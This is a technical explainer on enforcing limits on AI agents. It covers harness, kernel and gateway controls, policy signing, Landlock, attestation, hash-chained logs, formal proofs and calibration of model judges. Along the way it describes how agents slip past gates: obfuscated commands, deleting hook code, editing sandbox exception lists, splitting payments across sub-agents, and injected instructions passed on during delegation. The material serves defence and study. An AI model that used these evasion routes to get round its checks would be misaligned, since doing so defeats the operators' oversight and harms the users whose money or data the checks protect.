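A control's own log can't show which actions it missed, so Toyoda and colleagues compared each control's log with records from an independent kernel sensor. In every run, a real harness replayed the same 15 actions without a model. Before each run, they tried an action that the policy should refuse, and continued only once the control had refused it and logged the refusal. If the control later logged a refusal, they used the sensor's records to confirm that the action had not happened.

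Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, two were direct network connections, and six wrote files, started programs or accessed credentials. Checks inside the harness covered the seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect unchecked. A gateway that carried all the tool traffic covered the same seven. A network block prevented the two direct connections.

ActPlane, tested next, gave almost the opposite result. It checked seven of the eight actions that the harness had missed and stopped one of them, the launch of a program. It missed all seven tool calls and one of the direct network connections.

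ActPlane's score of seven out of 15 actions isn't directly comparable with the 13 out of 15 routes in the table. The test actions used only four of the routes, and according to the analysis a kernel check can cover all four, so in theory it could have scored 15. ActPlane fell short because a control in the kernel checks only the operations for which it has a suitable hook. It had no hook for the tool calls, and its developers had already documented the gap that let the network connection through. It also failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions the researchers tried, so they had to run it on another.

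The results for the other 11 routes, including all those marked "depends", are based on analysis alone. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, so a control whose policy approved everything would score as well as one that made every decision correctly.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane's decisions on 38 of the projects' rules. For each rule, they had a model write five sequences of actions, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. Some violations were direct tool calls, while others happened inside a script or behind a command that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations. Three controls that examine tool calls detected 34% to 40% of them, and almost none of those hidden behind harmless-looking commands. ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, mostly because the model that translated the rules had made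 them too broad.

Taneja and Weber found a similar weakness in their own gate, which classifies one shell command at a time. They rewrote dangerous commands using eight techniques that left the effects unchanged, and the gate detected an average of 52% across the techniques. It detected none of the cases where the danger came from a combination of commands. All of these commands reached the gate, but the text of a single command didn't contain enough information to identify the danger.

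### Ways to raise coverage

The simplest method is to *remove routes that the agent doesn't need*. According to Microsoft's *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent*, Copilot can use the tools on a tool server but not the other kinds of content they can offer. Microsoft doesn't present this as a safety measure, but it leaves fewer kinds of traffic to check. Similarly, if the payments assistant has no shell, it can't use one to start background processes or submit jobs to a scheduler. Removing routes also limits what the agent can do.

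Forcing an agent's traffic through one point lets the agent keep an ability while making its use easier to check. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that handles the agent's exchanges with GitHub. Before adding the real credential, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading code only to the branch the user chose. Because the proxy adds the credential, an agent that found another connection to GitHub wouldn't have the same authority.

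The operator can also put more inside the boundary, for example all of Claude Code instead of only its shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the built-in sandbox as insufficient on its own for an agent that works unattended.

A company that uses an agent hosted by its vendor may not control the agent's network, its code or the machine it runs on. If the vendor offers no way to add a check, Errico recommends putting one in the services that the agent calls. This suits the transfer cap well. Every transfer has to go through the payment service, so a limit there would apply even to requests that arrived by a route nobody had listed. An agent can delete files or run programs in many places, so those actions have no equivalent point for a check.

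Another option is to deny whatever the gate can't inspect, as Tether's stricter policy does with background processes, but this also blocks some legitimate work.

Finally, the operator can *combine checks in the kernel and the harness*. In Toyoda and colleagues' test, the two together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Blocking direct network connections would have stopped the remaining action. These figures come from adding up the results of separate runs, since the researchers didn't test the controls together.

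Combining checks works best if information can pass between them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy software with a particular tool, which also overwrites a source file. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands, allowed the command because it was what the user had requested. The paper's alternative runs the command in a sandbox first and gives the reviewing model a short report of its effects. The report showed the overwritten file, and the model blocked the command. With these reports, which had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, the reviewer doesn't have to interpret the raw record of system calls, which had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes.

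The agent also needs to know which rule it broke and how to comply. When ActPlane gave the agent this information, it complied after 98% of detected violations, compared with 31% when ActPlane gave only a generic refusal.

### Delegation to other agents

Suppose the payments assistant asks a second agent to process a batch of invoices. A gateway or a check in the assistant's harness covers the second agent only if both agents share the part of the harness that carries out tool calls, or if the second agent inherits the assistant's controls. Otherwise, the second agent could make unchecked payments while the assistant follows every rule.

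In ActPlane, the rules apply to the agent's process and every process it starts. A second agent that runs as one of these processes inherits the rules and can add stricter ones, but can't remove or weaken any. The rules don't cover a second agent on another machine, because the first machine's kernel can observe the connection to that agent but not what the agent does. Toyoda and colleagues say that a kernel check always covers delegation, which overstates its coverage of remote agents.

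Even if every action reaches a gate, the gate may lack the information it needs. Errico's specification requires a record of the user, the service account and the agent behind each action, and this record must be kept when one agent delegates to another. For example, if the gate applies the transfer cap to each agent's total separately, an assistant that splits a job among three other agents could send the same supplier 500 through each of them, or three times the cap in total, even though the gate checks every transfer.

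The purpose of the work can also get lost, as it did when Peters-Gill and colleagues' coordinating agent passed on an injected instruction as though it came from the user. Claude Code's auto mode has extra checks for this. The mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It applies its usual checks to sub-agents' actions and adds one check when an agent delegates a task and another when the result comes back. According to InfoQ (2026), the delegation check tests whether the task matches what the user wanted. This check can refuse the task, but the check on the result can only issue a warning.

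*DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each permission that an agent passes on to a stated purpose. In tests with a small model, information leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without this control and in 9 of 45 with it. The control didn't block anything in the 45 harmless workflows. All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job includes posting comments that outsiders can read. The agent used a channel that its purpose allowed, so checking more of its actions wouldn't have stopped these leaks.

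### Work that runs later

A check in the harness can examine the command an agent uses to start a background process, but not what the process does after the tool call ends. A kernel check that follows the agent's processes can still apply then.

Checks are harder to apply when an agent hands a job to a scheduler. The only immediate effect is a new entry in a list, such as "run this program at midnight". Because the scheduler starts it later, the program isn't a descendant of the agent's process, and rules attached to the agent's processes may not apply to it. Even if a gate approves the entry in the afternoon, the program file could change or the user could revoke the agent's access before midnight.

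The operator can address this by checking the action again when it takes effect. For a payment at midnight, the gate should use the totals and revocations as of midnight, and should still have a record of which user and agent the payment is for. It also helps if the scheduler starts a new session with its own controls instead of a bare program. According to Anthropic, each of Claude Code's scheduled tasks runs this way, as a full cloud session inside a virtual machine with restricted network access. The user doesn't choose a permission mode when creating the task, so its limits depend largely on which repositories and outside services the user lets it access.

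An agent can also cause later actions without a scheduler by changing a file that another program will read, such as the configuration files that NVIDIA's red team wants protected. Anthropic offers a sandbox for all of Claude Code that automatically blocks writes to some of these files, and advises users to block the rest. On Linux, the sandbox lists the protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover anything the agent creates during the session. Anthropic therefore recommends that users review those files after leaving an agent to work unattended.

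## Protecting the rules, the enforcing program and the records from change

An operator who reviews configuration files after an agent has worked unattended can find a harmful change only after the agent has made it. To prevent or reliably detect such changes, the operator has to protect four things: the policy, the program that enforces it, the settings that route the agent's actions to that program, and the records. The table shows who might alter each one for the payments assistant.

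| What needs protection | Who could alter it | What can stop or expose them |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, such as the cap of 500 | The agent, if it can write to the file, or anyone who can reinstate an old version | Separate ownership, updates that can only narrow permissions, signatures with version numbers |
| The enforcing program | The agent, the machine's administrator, or the vendor through an update | Kernel restrictions that the agent can't lift, attestation |
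| The settings that connect the agent to the gate | The agent, the user, or anyone who contributes files to a shared project | Files that the agent can't write to, credentials that only the gate holds |
| The records | The agent, or whoever controls the machine that stores them | A hash chain with a copy of its latest value elsewhere, write-once storage |

### Ownership of the policy file

The simplest protection is to run the agent under one account and have another account own the policy file. When the agent's programs try to write to the file, the kernel checks their account against the file's permissions and blocks the write. The folder needs the same protection because, on Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file in it and create a new file with the same name. The operator can prevent both by making the whole folder read-only inside the agent's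 sandbox.

An agent with administrator rights can undo these protections, so the operator has to withhold those rights or keep the policy on a different machine.

### Permissions that can only narrow

A read-only file works well for a payment cap but not for permissions that depend on the task. In Progent, the system in which a model writes the rules for each task, the model can also revise them while the agent works. Shi and colleagues limit what these revisions can do. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A revised policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

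*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

so that it allows nothing new. Any other revision counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the example of the agent that carries out the tasks in Alice's email, the policy develops as follows:

1. The agent may only search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack. The model proposes permission to read messages, look up the user's Slack details and post. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
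3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing posts only to that account. This is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
4. The agent reads the injected instruction to forward the inbox. If the instruction deceives the model into proposing permission to send email, that is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the new rules with the old ones. For each tool, it searches for arguments that only the new rules allow. If the model replaced one permitted recipient with another, the number of permissions would stay the same, but the solver would find the new recipient and classify the change as an expansion.

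The set of permitted calls is guaranteed not to grow without approval, so the protection depends on how carefully expansions are approved. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The attack success rate of 1.0% therefore didn't depend on anyone refusing an expansion. Most of the protection came from the rules the model wrote at the start, which reduced the rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without any revision. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person to review each of those might be practical.

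Narrowing permissions can also do harm. An injected instruction could cause the model to remove a permission that the task needs, and that change would take effect without approval.

### Rules that other rules can't override

Organisations also need rules that apply to every task, so Progent has fixed policies that people write by hand. The engine checks the fixed policy before the task's own policy, and if the fixed policy explicitly allows or forbids a call, that decision is final. A fixed ban on sending email to outside addresses therefore holds whatever the model writes.

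Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that adding a task policy never allows a call that the fixed policy alone would block. Their procedure doesn't provide this. The fixed policy alone blocks any call its rules don't mention, but when a task policy is added, the engine passes those calls to the task policy, which may allow them. The task policy can't override the fixed policy's explicit prohibitions or narrow its explicit permissions. An operator should therefore write the most important rules as prohibitions and use fixed permissions sparingly.

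In Tether, the gate that tracks labels on files, a policy can *require* another policy, and an action then goes ahead only if both allow it. Suppose the payments policy requires a policy that forbids transfers above 500. If someone adds a rule allowing any transfer to the plumber, a transfer of 600 to the plumber still fails. Sistla and colleagues prove that no local rule, default or additional grant can override a required policy.

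The theorem covers only additions to a policy. Someone who can edit the file could delete the line that requires the cap or raise the cap in the required policy, so the file still needs its own protection.

### Signed policies and old versions

If the policy travels over a network or sits on a machine that the operator doesn't fully trust, the gate can check a digital signature. The operator signs the policy with a private key, and the gate holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. An agent that changes the cap from 500 to 5,000 can't produce a valid signature without the private key, so the gate rejects the new file.

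A signature doesn't stop someone from reinstating an old policy. Suppose version 3 had a cap of 5,000, and the operator reduced it to 500 in version 4. The signature on version 3 is still valid. To prevent a rollback, the gate has to remember which version it last accepted:

1. The operator puts a version number inside the signed policy, so that nobody can change the number without invalidating the signature.
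2. The gate checks the signature.
3. It compares the version number with the highest it has accepted, and rejects anything lower.
4. If it accepts a newer version, it stores the new number before applying the policy.

The stored number needs protection too. If the agent can reset it, or restore the whole machine from an old backup, the gate will accept version 3 again. Some security chips have a counter that can only go up, which is a good place to store the number. An operator who wants to return to an earlier cap must sign it again with a new version number.

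An attacker could also keep version 4 from reaching the gate. Version numbers don't prevent this, because the gate has never received anything newer than version 3. Policies can carry an expiry date, after which the gate refuses to make payments until it receives a new policy. This works only if the attacker can't set the clock, and a failure to deliver policies can stop legitimate payments.

### Restrictions that a program can tighten but not lift

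The operator can keep the gate's program file safe through ownership, as with the policy. But the gate is also a running process, and an agent on the same machine might try to stop it or alter its memory. Linux has several restrictions that a process can place on itself and can't remove afterwards. A small launcher can apply them before it starts the agent:

1. It closes any files that the agent shouldn't have, because later restrictions may not apply to files that are already open.
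2. It sets a flag called no_new_privs. Some programs normally run with more rights than the user who starts them, and this flag prevents a process from gaining rights in that way. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, no process can unset the flag, and every process it starts inherits it.
3. It applies a set of Landlock rules, for example allowing the agent to read system files but write only in its workspace.
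4. It installs a seccomp filter, which limits the system calls available. The agent can add more filters but can't remove this one.
5. It starts the agent, which inherits all of these restrictions and passes them on to every program it runs.

*Landlock*, the feature's official documentation (Salaün, 2026), explains why adding rules can't loosen the restrictions. Each new set of rules forms another layer, and an action succeeds only if every layer allows it. If the launcher permits writing only in the workspace and the agent adds a layer that permits writing everywhere, the agent can still write only in the workspace. The permitted actions are the intersection of the sets that each layer allows, so another layer can't add to them.

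Landlock also helps protect a gate that runs outside the restrictions. A restricted process can't use the kernel's debugging functions to inspect or change a process that has more access than it does. The launcher can also block the agent from sending signals to outside processes, since a signal could shut the gate down.

The guarantee has several gaps that an operator needs to know about:

- *Permissions and ownership.* Landlock can't currently stop a process from changing the permissions or the owner of a file. The operator therefore still needs separate accounts, so that the agent doesn't own the files that matter.
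- *Threads.* A program can run several threads, or lines of execution, at once. By default the rules bind only the thread that applies them and whatever it starts later, although newer kernels can apply them to the whole process.
- *Network destinations.* Landlock's network rules refer to port numbers, so they can't distinguish two websites that use the same port.
- *Older kernels.* The documentation recommends that applications use whatever restrictions the kernel supports and do without the rest. Its sample code continues without any Landlock restrictions if the kernel has none. This makes sense for an ordinary application that wants extra protection where available. A launcher for an agent should refuse to start if a required restriction is missing.

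Even without these gaps, the restrictions apply only to the processes that inherit them, and only until those processes end. The operator can't loosen them for a running agent, but can start a new agent without them.

### Attesting to the program that is running

The payments company may want evidence that the operator's machine is running the approved gate and not a modified copy. The machine can't simply send a message to that effect, because a modified gate could send the same message. Hardware attestation uses a security chip to provide better evidence:

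1. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, each piece of software calculates a digest of the next piece before running it. A digest is a short value that changes if the data changes. The start-up code measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the gate and its policy. The chip combines each digest *d* with the value *m* already in its register, replacing *m* with *H*(*m*, *d*), where *H* is a hash function. Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice.
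2. *Signed report.* The payment service sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. *Comparison.* The service checks the signature and the random number, which shows that the report isn't an old one. It then compares the register's value with the one it expects from the approved software.

If the values match, the service can issue a short-lived credential. If they don't, it refuses, and the modified gate can't make payments. Attestation depends on this refusal because the report alone doesn't block anything.

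A matching value shows which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software has flaws or whether someone has taken control of it since it started. It also doesn't cover any part that the start-up sequence didn't measure. If the gate reads its policy from a file that can change later, it must measure or verify that file at every read.

Every update changes the expected value, so an operator who uses attestation must decide which versions to accept. Many agent setups leave that decision to the vendor. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, describes a setup that pins the versions of two sandbox components but lets Claude Code follow the latest release, subject to a minimum version. Security fixes therefore arrive quickly, but the operator doesn't approve each change the vendor makes to a program that helps enforce the limits.

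### The settings that connect the agent to the gate

An attacker may not need to change the policy or the gate if the agent can stop sending its actions to the gate. A developer can install AEGIS, the gate designed by Yuan and colleagues, with two lines of code. These lines modify the software libraries that receive the model's responses, so that each tool call goes to the gate first. If somebody deletes them, the gate, its policies and its log remain intact, but no tool calls reach the gate. Yuan and colleagues assume that the code on the agent's side is trustworthy, and they exclude calls that go around it.

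Settings can also create exceptions that are easy to miss. In the setup that Apache Magpie describes, the user can list commands that run outside the sandbox with no network filter. The list includes GitHub's command-line program, which can send data to any GitHub project the user can write to. An agent that could add a command to this list could run that command outside the sandbox without defeating any of the sandbox's restrictions.

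These settings often sit in the project folder, where the agent has permission to write. NVIDIA warns that a harmful hook committed to a shared project can affect everyone who copies it, so a change made by one person's agent may cause another person's gate to fail. This is one reason NVIDIA bans agents from changing such files.

The operator can also make disconnecting the gate useless to the agent by giving only the gate the payment credential, as with the proxies described earlier. An agent that avoids the gate then can't make payments. The operator can detect other failures by comparing the gate's log with the payment service's records. A payment that appears only in the service's records must have taken another route.

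### A hash chain of four payments

The comparison with the payment service works only if nobody has altered the gate's log. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by linking each entry to everything before it. If *r*(*i*) is the record of event *i* and *H* is a hash function, the chain's value after that event is

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

The latest value is called the head of the chain. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which Yuan and colleagues chose, but this example uses a toy function that is easier to follow. It starts from *h*(0) = 0. For each payment, it multiplies the previous value by 31, adds the amount, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the assistant makes payments of 200, 250, 100 and 50, and someone later changes the second record from 250 to 25.

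| Entry | Original amount | Original value | Altered amount | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 100 | 050 | 100 | 075 |
| 4 | 50 | 600 | 50 | 375 |

If the attacker changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the value for entry 2 gets 225, but the log contains 450. If the attacker also changes 450 to 225, entry 2 looks correct, but the value for entry 3 should now be 075 and the log contains 050. Any partial change leaves such a mismatch.

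The attacker can avoid a mismatch by recalculating every value from entry 2 onwards. The log then contains 200, 225, 075 and 375, which are consistent with the altered payments. An auditor who has only the log can't detect the change. But if the gate sent the head, 600, to another machine after the fourth payment, an auditor can compare it with the log, which now ends in 375, and see that the log was changed.

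A copy of the head also reveals missing entries. If the attacker deletes the fourth payment, the remaining three form a valid chain that ends in 050, and only the outside copy shows that another entry followed. The less often the gate sends the head, the more an attacker can hide. If it sends the head once an hour, someone who takes over the machine can rewrite up to an hour of entries, and the log will still match the last copy.

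The toy function would be useless in practice because it is easy to find other payments that lead to 600. SHA-256 produces 256-bit values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same value.

Log entries can be signed, as in AEGIS, where each agent has its own signing key. An outsider who can edit the log but lacks the key can't rewrite entries, although they can still delete the most recent ones. Anyone who also has the key can rebuild and re-sign the whole chain, so the key should be stored where the agent can't read it.

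A hash chain is only tamper-evident, since it can reveal a change but can't prevent one. Write-once storage is tamper-resistant, because it blocks changes and deletions for a set period. Amazon's S3 storage service has a mode in which no user, including the account owner, can delete a protected record before the period ends, although the owner can still close the entire account, which deletes its records. Write-once storage also preserves mistakes, such as personal data that the gate should not have logged.

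Detecting changes after the fact works for a log, which people read later. It protects the cap poorly, since the assistant could send the money before anyone noticed that the cap had changed. Neither method makes the log complete or true, because both preserve whatever the gate wrote, including false entries written after someone had taken over the gate.

### A scale of enforcement strength

These protections differ in how firmly they bind the agent. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme published in March 2026, offers a way to compare them. It scores sandboxes separately on isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Its scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines five levels of strength.

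| Level | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing enforces a limit | An unrestricted network |
| 1 | Cooperative | The confined program can ignore, leave or reverse the limit | A proxy setting that a program may disregard |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit, and the operator can reconfigure it from outside | A policy engine that can load new rules while running |
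| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session | Landlock and seccomp |
| 4 | Structural | The resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates it | A sandbox with no network device |

Scoring each area separately is useful because a sandbox can be strong in one area and weak in another. The taxonomy gives E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, a 4 for isolation but a 1 for credentials, because an agent can read any secrets placed in its environment. According to the guide, a limit enforced inside the sandbox can't be stronger than the sandbox's isolation, since a program that escapes the sandbox also escapes the limit. A credential proxy or log outside the sandbox doesn't have this weakness.

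The scale is less reliable as a measure of immutability, because it combines how hard a limit is to bypass with who can change it. By definition, not even the operator can weaken a level 3 limit during a session. Yet the guide gives a 3 to firewall rules and to the kernel's limits on memory and processor time, which an administrator can usually change at any moment. It gives the same score to a cryptographic log, which reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. A credential proxy gets a 4 because the secret never enters the sandbox, although the operator can configure the proxy to use that secret for more sites.

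The published scores are also provisional. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly all are based on documentation, not tests. Some are hard to reconcile with the guide, which limits any control with an escape hatch to level 1. Claude Code's network limit gets a 3, for example, although by default Claude Code may ask to run a blocked command outside its sandbox.

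### What machine-checked proofs establish

A gate that nobody can alter may still contain mistakes, and immutability would preserve them. A machine-checked proof can rule out some mistakes for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. But the proof rules out only the mistakes that its exact statement covers.

Sistla and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean to prove four properties of Tether's policy language, whatever policy someone writes in it:

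- Adding permissive rules to a policy never overrides one of its denials.
- Nothing in a policy can override another policy that it requires.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action leaves the gate's record of labels and privileges unchanged.

They also prove seven properties of the particular policy they tested. These hold for sequences of permitted actions of any length:

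- If a run starts without secret data in the agent's context, data labelled Secret never enters it.
- Once the agent has observed sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't gain further privileges.
- It can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After observing sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't change even most of those exceptions.
- Secret data reaches only the local network, and sensitive data only the local network and the application's own services.
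- Nothing goes to a site on the list of blocked sites.
- If the operator lists permitted sites, the agent can't exchange data with any others outside the local network and the application's services.

A proof of this kind works by induction. It shows that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds before a permitted action, it still holds afterwards. The property therefore holds after any number of permitted actions. Sistla and colleagues had a language model write the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean checks every step and rejects any proof with a mistake. Lean can't check whether the theorem expresses what the operator wanted, so a person still has to read the theorem's statement.

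The published policy's default list of blocked sites is empty, so the theorem about blocked sites is true but protects nothing until the operator fills in the list. The default list of permitted sites includes every site, and any file or website without a label counts as Public and Trusted. If the operator forgets to label the customer file, the agent can upload it without violating any of the seven properties.

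The theorems also assume that Tether correctly translates system calls into abstract actions. To test this translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations for which they knew the correct abstract actions. They carried out each sequence using randomly chosen real commands and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. Such tests can find errors but can't show that none remain. The guarantee also depends on the rest of Tether's trusted computing base, which includes Lean's checker and compiler.

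The developers of Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, have proved several properties of a Lean model of its decision engine, including that a prohibition always overrides a permission. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, so the developers give both engine and model large numbers of random requests and check that they make the same decisions. Tether avoids this gap between the model and the running program because Lean runs the same policy definition that the proofs are about, although Sistla and colleagues suggest Cedar's approach for anyone who needs a faster version.

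seL4 is a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers first published a proof in 2009 that its code, written in the language C, does what its specification describes. Later work proved that the kernel can keep programs from altering or reading one another's data in suitable configurations, and extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors.

| | What the proof covers | How it relates to the running software | What it takes as given |
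|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | The policy language and one policy, over sequences of abstract actions | Lean runs the policy itself, and tests check the translation from system calls | The kernel, tracing, file layer, proxy, translation, and Lean |
| Cedar | A model of the engine that decides individual requests | Random tests compare the model with the production engine | That testing has found the differences, and that applications supply correct facts |
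| seL4 | A whole small kernel | The proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the compiled program | The hardware, the start-up code and some low-level code |

seL4 could in principle replace one of Tether's largest assumptions, the correctness of the kernel. But Tether runs on Linux, which has many millions of lines and no comparable proof, and coding agents depend on ordinary Linux programs. A small gate on seL4, with the agent confined to a virtual machine beside it, would be more realistic than moving the agent's whole environment.

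For the transfer cap, a proof could establish that no sequence of permitted transfers takes the total in the model above 500. This would be valuable because it would cover every order and combination of transfers, but it would assume that the model's definition of a transfer matches the payment service's. If the service offers standing orders and the model doesn't include them, the assistant could set up a monthly payment of 5,000 without contradicting the proof. If the gate reads 500 as pounds and the service treats it as another currency, the model's total would be correct but the user would lose an amount nobody intended.

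### The key that remains

Suppose the operator combines these protections to keep the assistant from raising its own cap. For each one, we can ask who could still defeat it:

- The gate accepts only signed policies. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a higher cap.
- The gate contains the public key that verifies the signature. Whoever can replace the gate can put in a different key.
- The payment service gives credentials only to a gate with an approved measurement. Whoever edits the service's list of approved measurements can admit a modified gate.
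- The service believes the measurement because the chip's manufacturer vouches for the chip's key. Whoever controls the manufacturer's own signing key can vouch for a false one.

Adding another protection doesn't remove the need to trust somebody, because something has to determine whether the new protection is genuine, and somebody controls that. Saltzer and Schroeder's questions about who can change a list, and who can change the list of those who may change it, lead to the same conclusion. The operator can choose who the trusted parties are, keep the agent from being one of them, and require several of them to act together.

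Even destroying the signing key wouldn't remove the need for trust, because whoever controls the payment account could set up another gate with a new key and a different cap.

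## Checks that rest on judgement, by models and by people

A gate can enforce the transfer cap by adding up payments, but the rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to check. A program can look up the recipient in a list and search the email for anything shaped like a card number. But it would find nothing in "Maria starts chemotherapy on Monday, so the rent will be late", which reveals private information about Maria's health. To recognise this, the gate needs a model or a person to judge the email, and either can be wrong.

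An operator can make the judge immutable by fixing its weights, its instructions and its blocking threshold. The agent then can't weaken the judge, but the judge also keeps its mistakes. If it doesn't recognise medical details in Portuguese, it will let them through every time, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it until someone with the authority to change the judge corrects it.

### Two kinds of error

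A judge's *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that it allows. Its *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Neither number means much alone, since a judge that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

Most judges produce a score, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Suppose a judge scores ten emails from 0 to 100. The five that break the rule get 35, 60, 75, 90 and 95, and the five harmless ones get 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70. The threshold determines how many rule-breaking emails the gate lets through and how many harmless ones it blocks.

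| Threshold | Violations missed | Harmless emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold avoids both false blocks and misses, because one harmless email scores higher than two of the violations. The *frontier* is the lowest false-block rate that any decision rule can achieve at each miss rate, given the same information. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show that no combination of judges or wrapper can do better than this frontier. A better model can get closer to it, but going beyond it requires more information about the action.

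### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent makes *H* attempts to break the rule, and the judge misses each one with probability *b*, independently of the others. The judge stops all of them with probability (1 − *b*)^*H*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *b*)^*H*

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
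| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A judge that catches 99% of violations has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 attempts through. To keep that risk at 5%, its miss rate has to be about 0.05%, or one miss in 2,000.

The formula counts only attempts to break the rule. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has a 1% chance of being a violation, a judge with a 1% miss rate lets a violation through in about 1% of such runs. The high figures apply to an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or one that keeps trying to break the rule.

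They also assume that the misses are independent. If the agent sends the same email 100 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the judge misses either all 100 or none, and the total risk stays at 1%. At the other extreme, the misses could be spread out so that exactly one attempt in every 100 gets through, which makes the total risk 100%. Without independence, we know only that the total lies between *b* and *H* × *b* (or 100%, if that is smaller). The upper limit is still useful when *b* is tiny. With a miss rate of 0.05%, the risk over 100 attempts is at most 5%, however the misses are related. If an attacker learns from each refusal, the risk can exceed even this limit, because the miss rate measured on earlier attempts no longer applies to later ones.

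### Calibrating a judge on past violations

Operators rarely know a judge's miss rate in advance, but they can choose a threshold using examples of past violations. The method that Ray uses, conformal calibration, works as follows for a single action:

1. Collect *n* examples of violations and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate, δ.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by δ and round down to a whole number, *k*.
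4. Set the threshold at the *k*th lowest score. If *k* is zero, block everything.

If no two scores are equal, a new violation from the same pool as 17 past ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 18, so the chance that it scores below all the others is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. A gate that blocks everything scoring at least as high as the lowest past violation therefore misses at most 5.6% of new violations on average. That meets a target of 10% but not one of 5%, which requires at least 19 examples. Keeping the risk over 100 actions to 5% requires a miss rate of 0.05% per action, and therefore at least 1,999 examples.

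Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. The judges varied widely in how well they told the two apart. Given one item of each kind, the weakest judge would score the attacker's goal higher about 66% of the time and the best about 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better.

Ray used half the items to set each threshold and the other half to test it, so each calibration had only 17 or 18 violations. With so few examples, all 23 judges had to block everything at a target of 5%, and a far better judge would have had to do the same. At 10%, the threshold is the lowest score among the violations, which can be very low. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of violations at that target and wrongly blocked 78% of harmless requests.

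The judges received only an instruction, without the tool call or anything that happened before it, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context. A judge with more information might do much better, so the 78% is a poor guide to how well a deployed system would do.

In a second experiment, Ray had judges screen a working agent's tool calls, with 949 runs for each judge. A small judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. On office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the judge, completion fell from 26% to 16%. A larger judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of runs, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

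The calibration guarantee holds only if future violations resemble past ones as closely as if both came from the same pool. It is also an average over the samples an operator might have collected, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that misses more violations. Attackers have a strong incentive to break the condition by producing violations unlike those in the sample. When Ray made a small change to what 11 of the judges read, without changing the violations themselves, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11. An operator can allow for such changes by calibrating to a stricter target, but this requires a proven limit on how much the changes can raise the miss rate, which tests on a few examples can't establish.

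### What the judge needs to know

The same action can be acceptable in one situation and forbidden in another, so *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests each scenario under four different authorisations. Supplying this context helps only if the model can use it. Ray tested three models from one family on 123 pairs of cases. The action and wording were identical within each pair, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted material in the other. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest, and the smallest never distinguished between the two versions.

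For shell commands, the missing information is often what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a standard command for clearing old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, while in another the project's configuration makes it delete the source code. A judge that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases.

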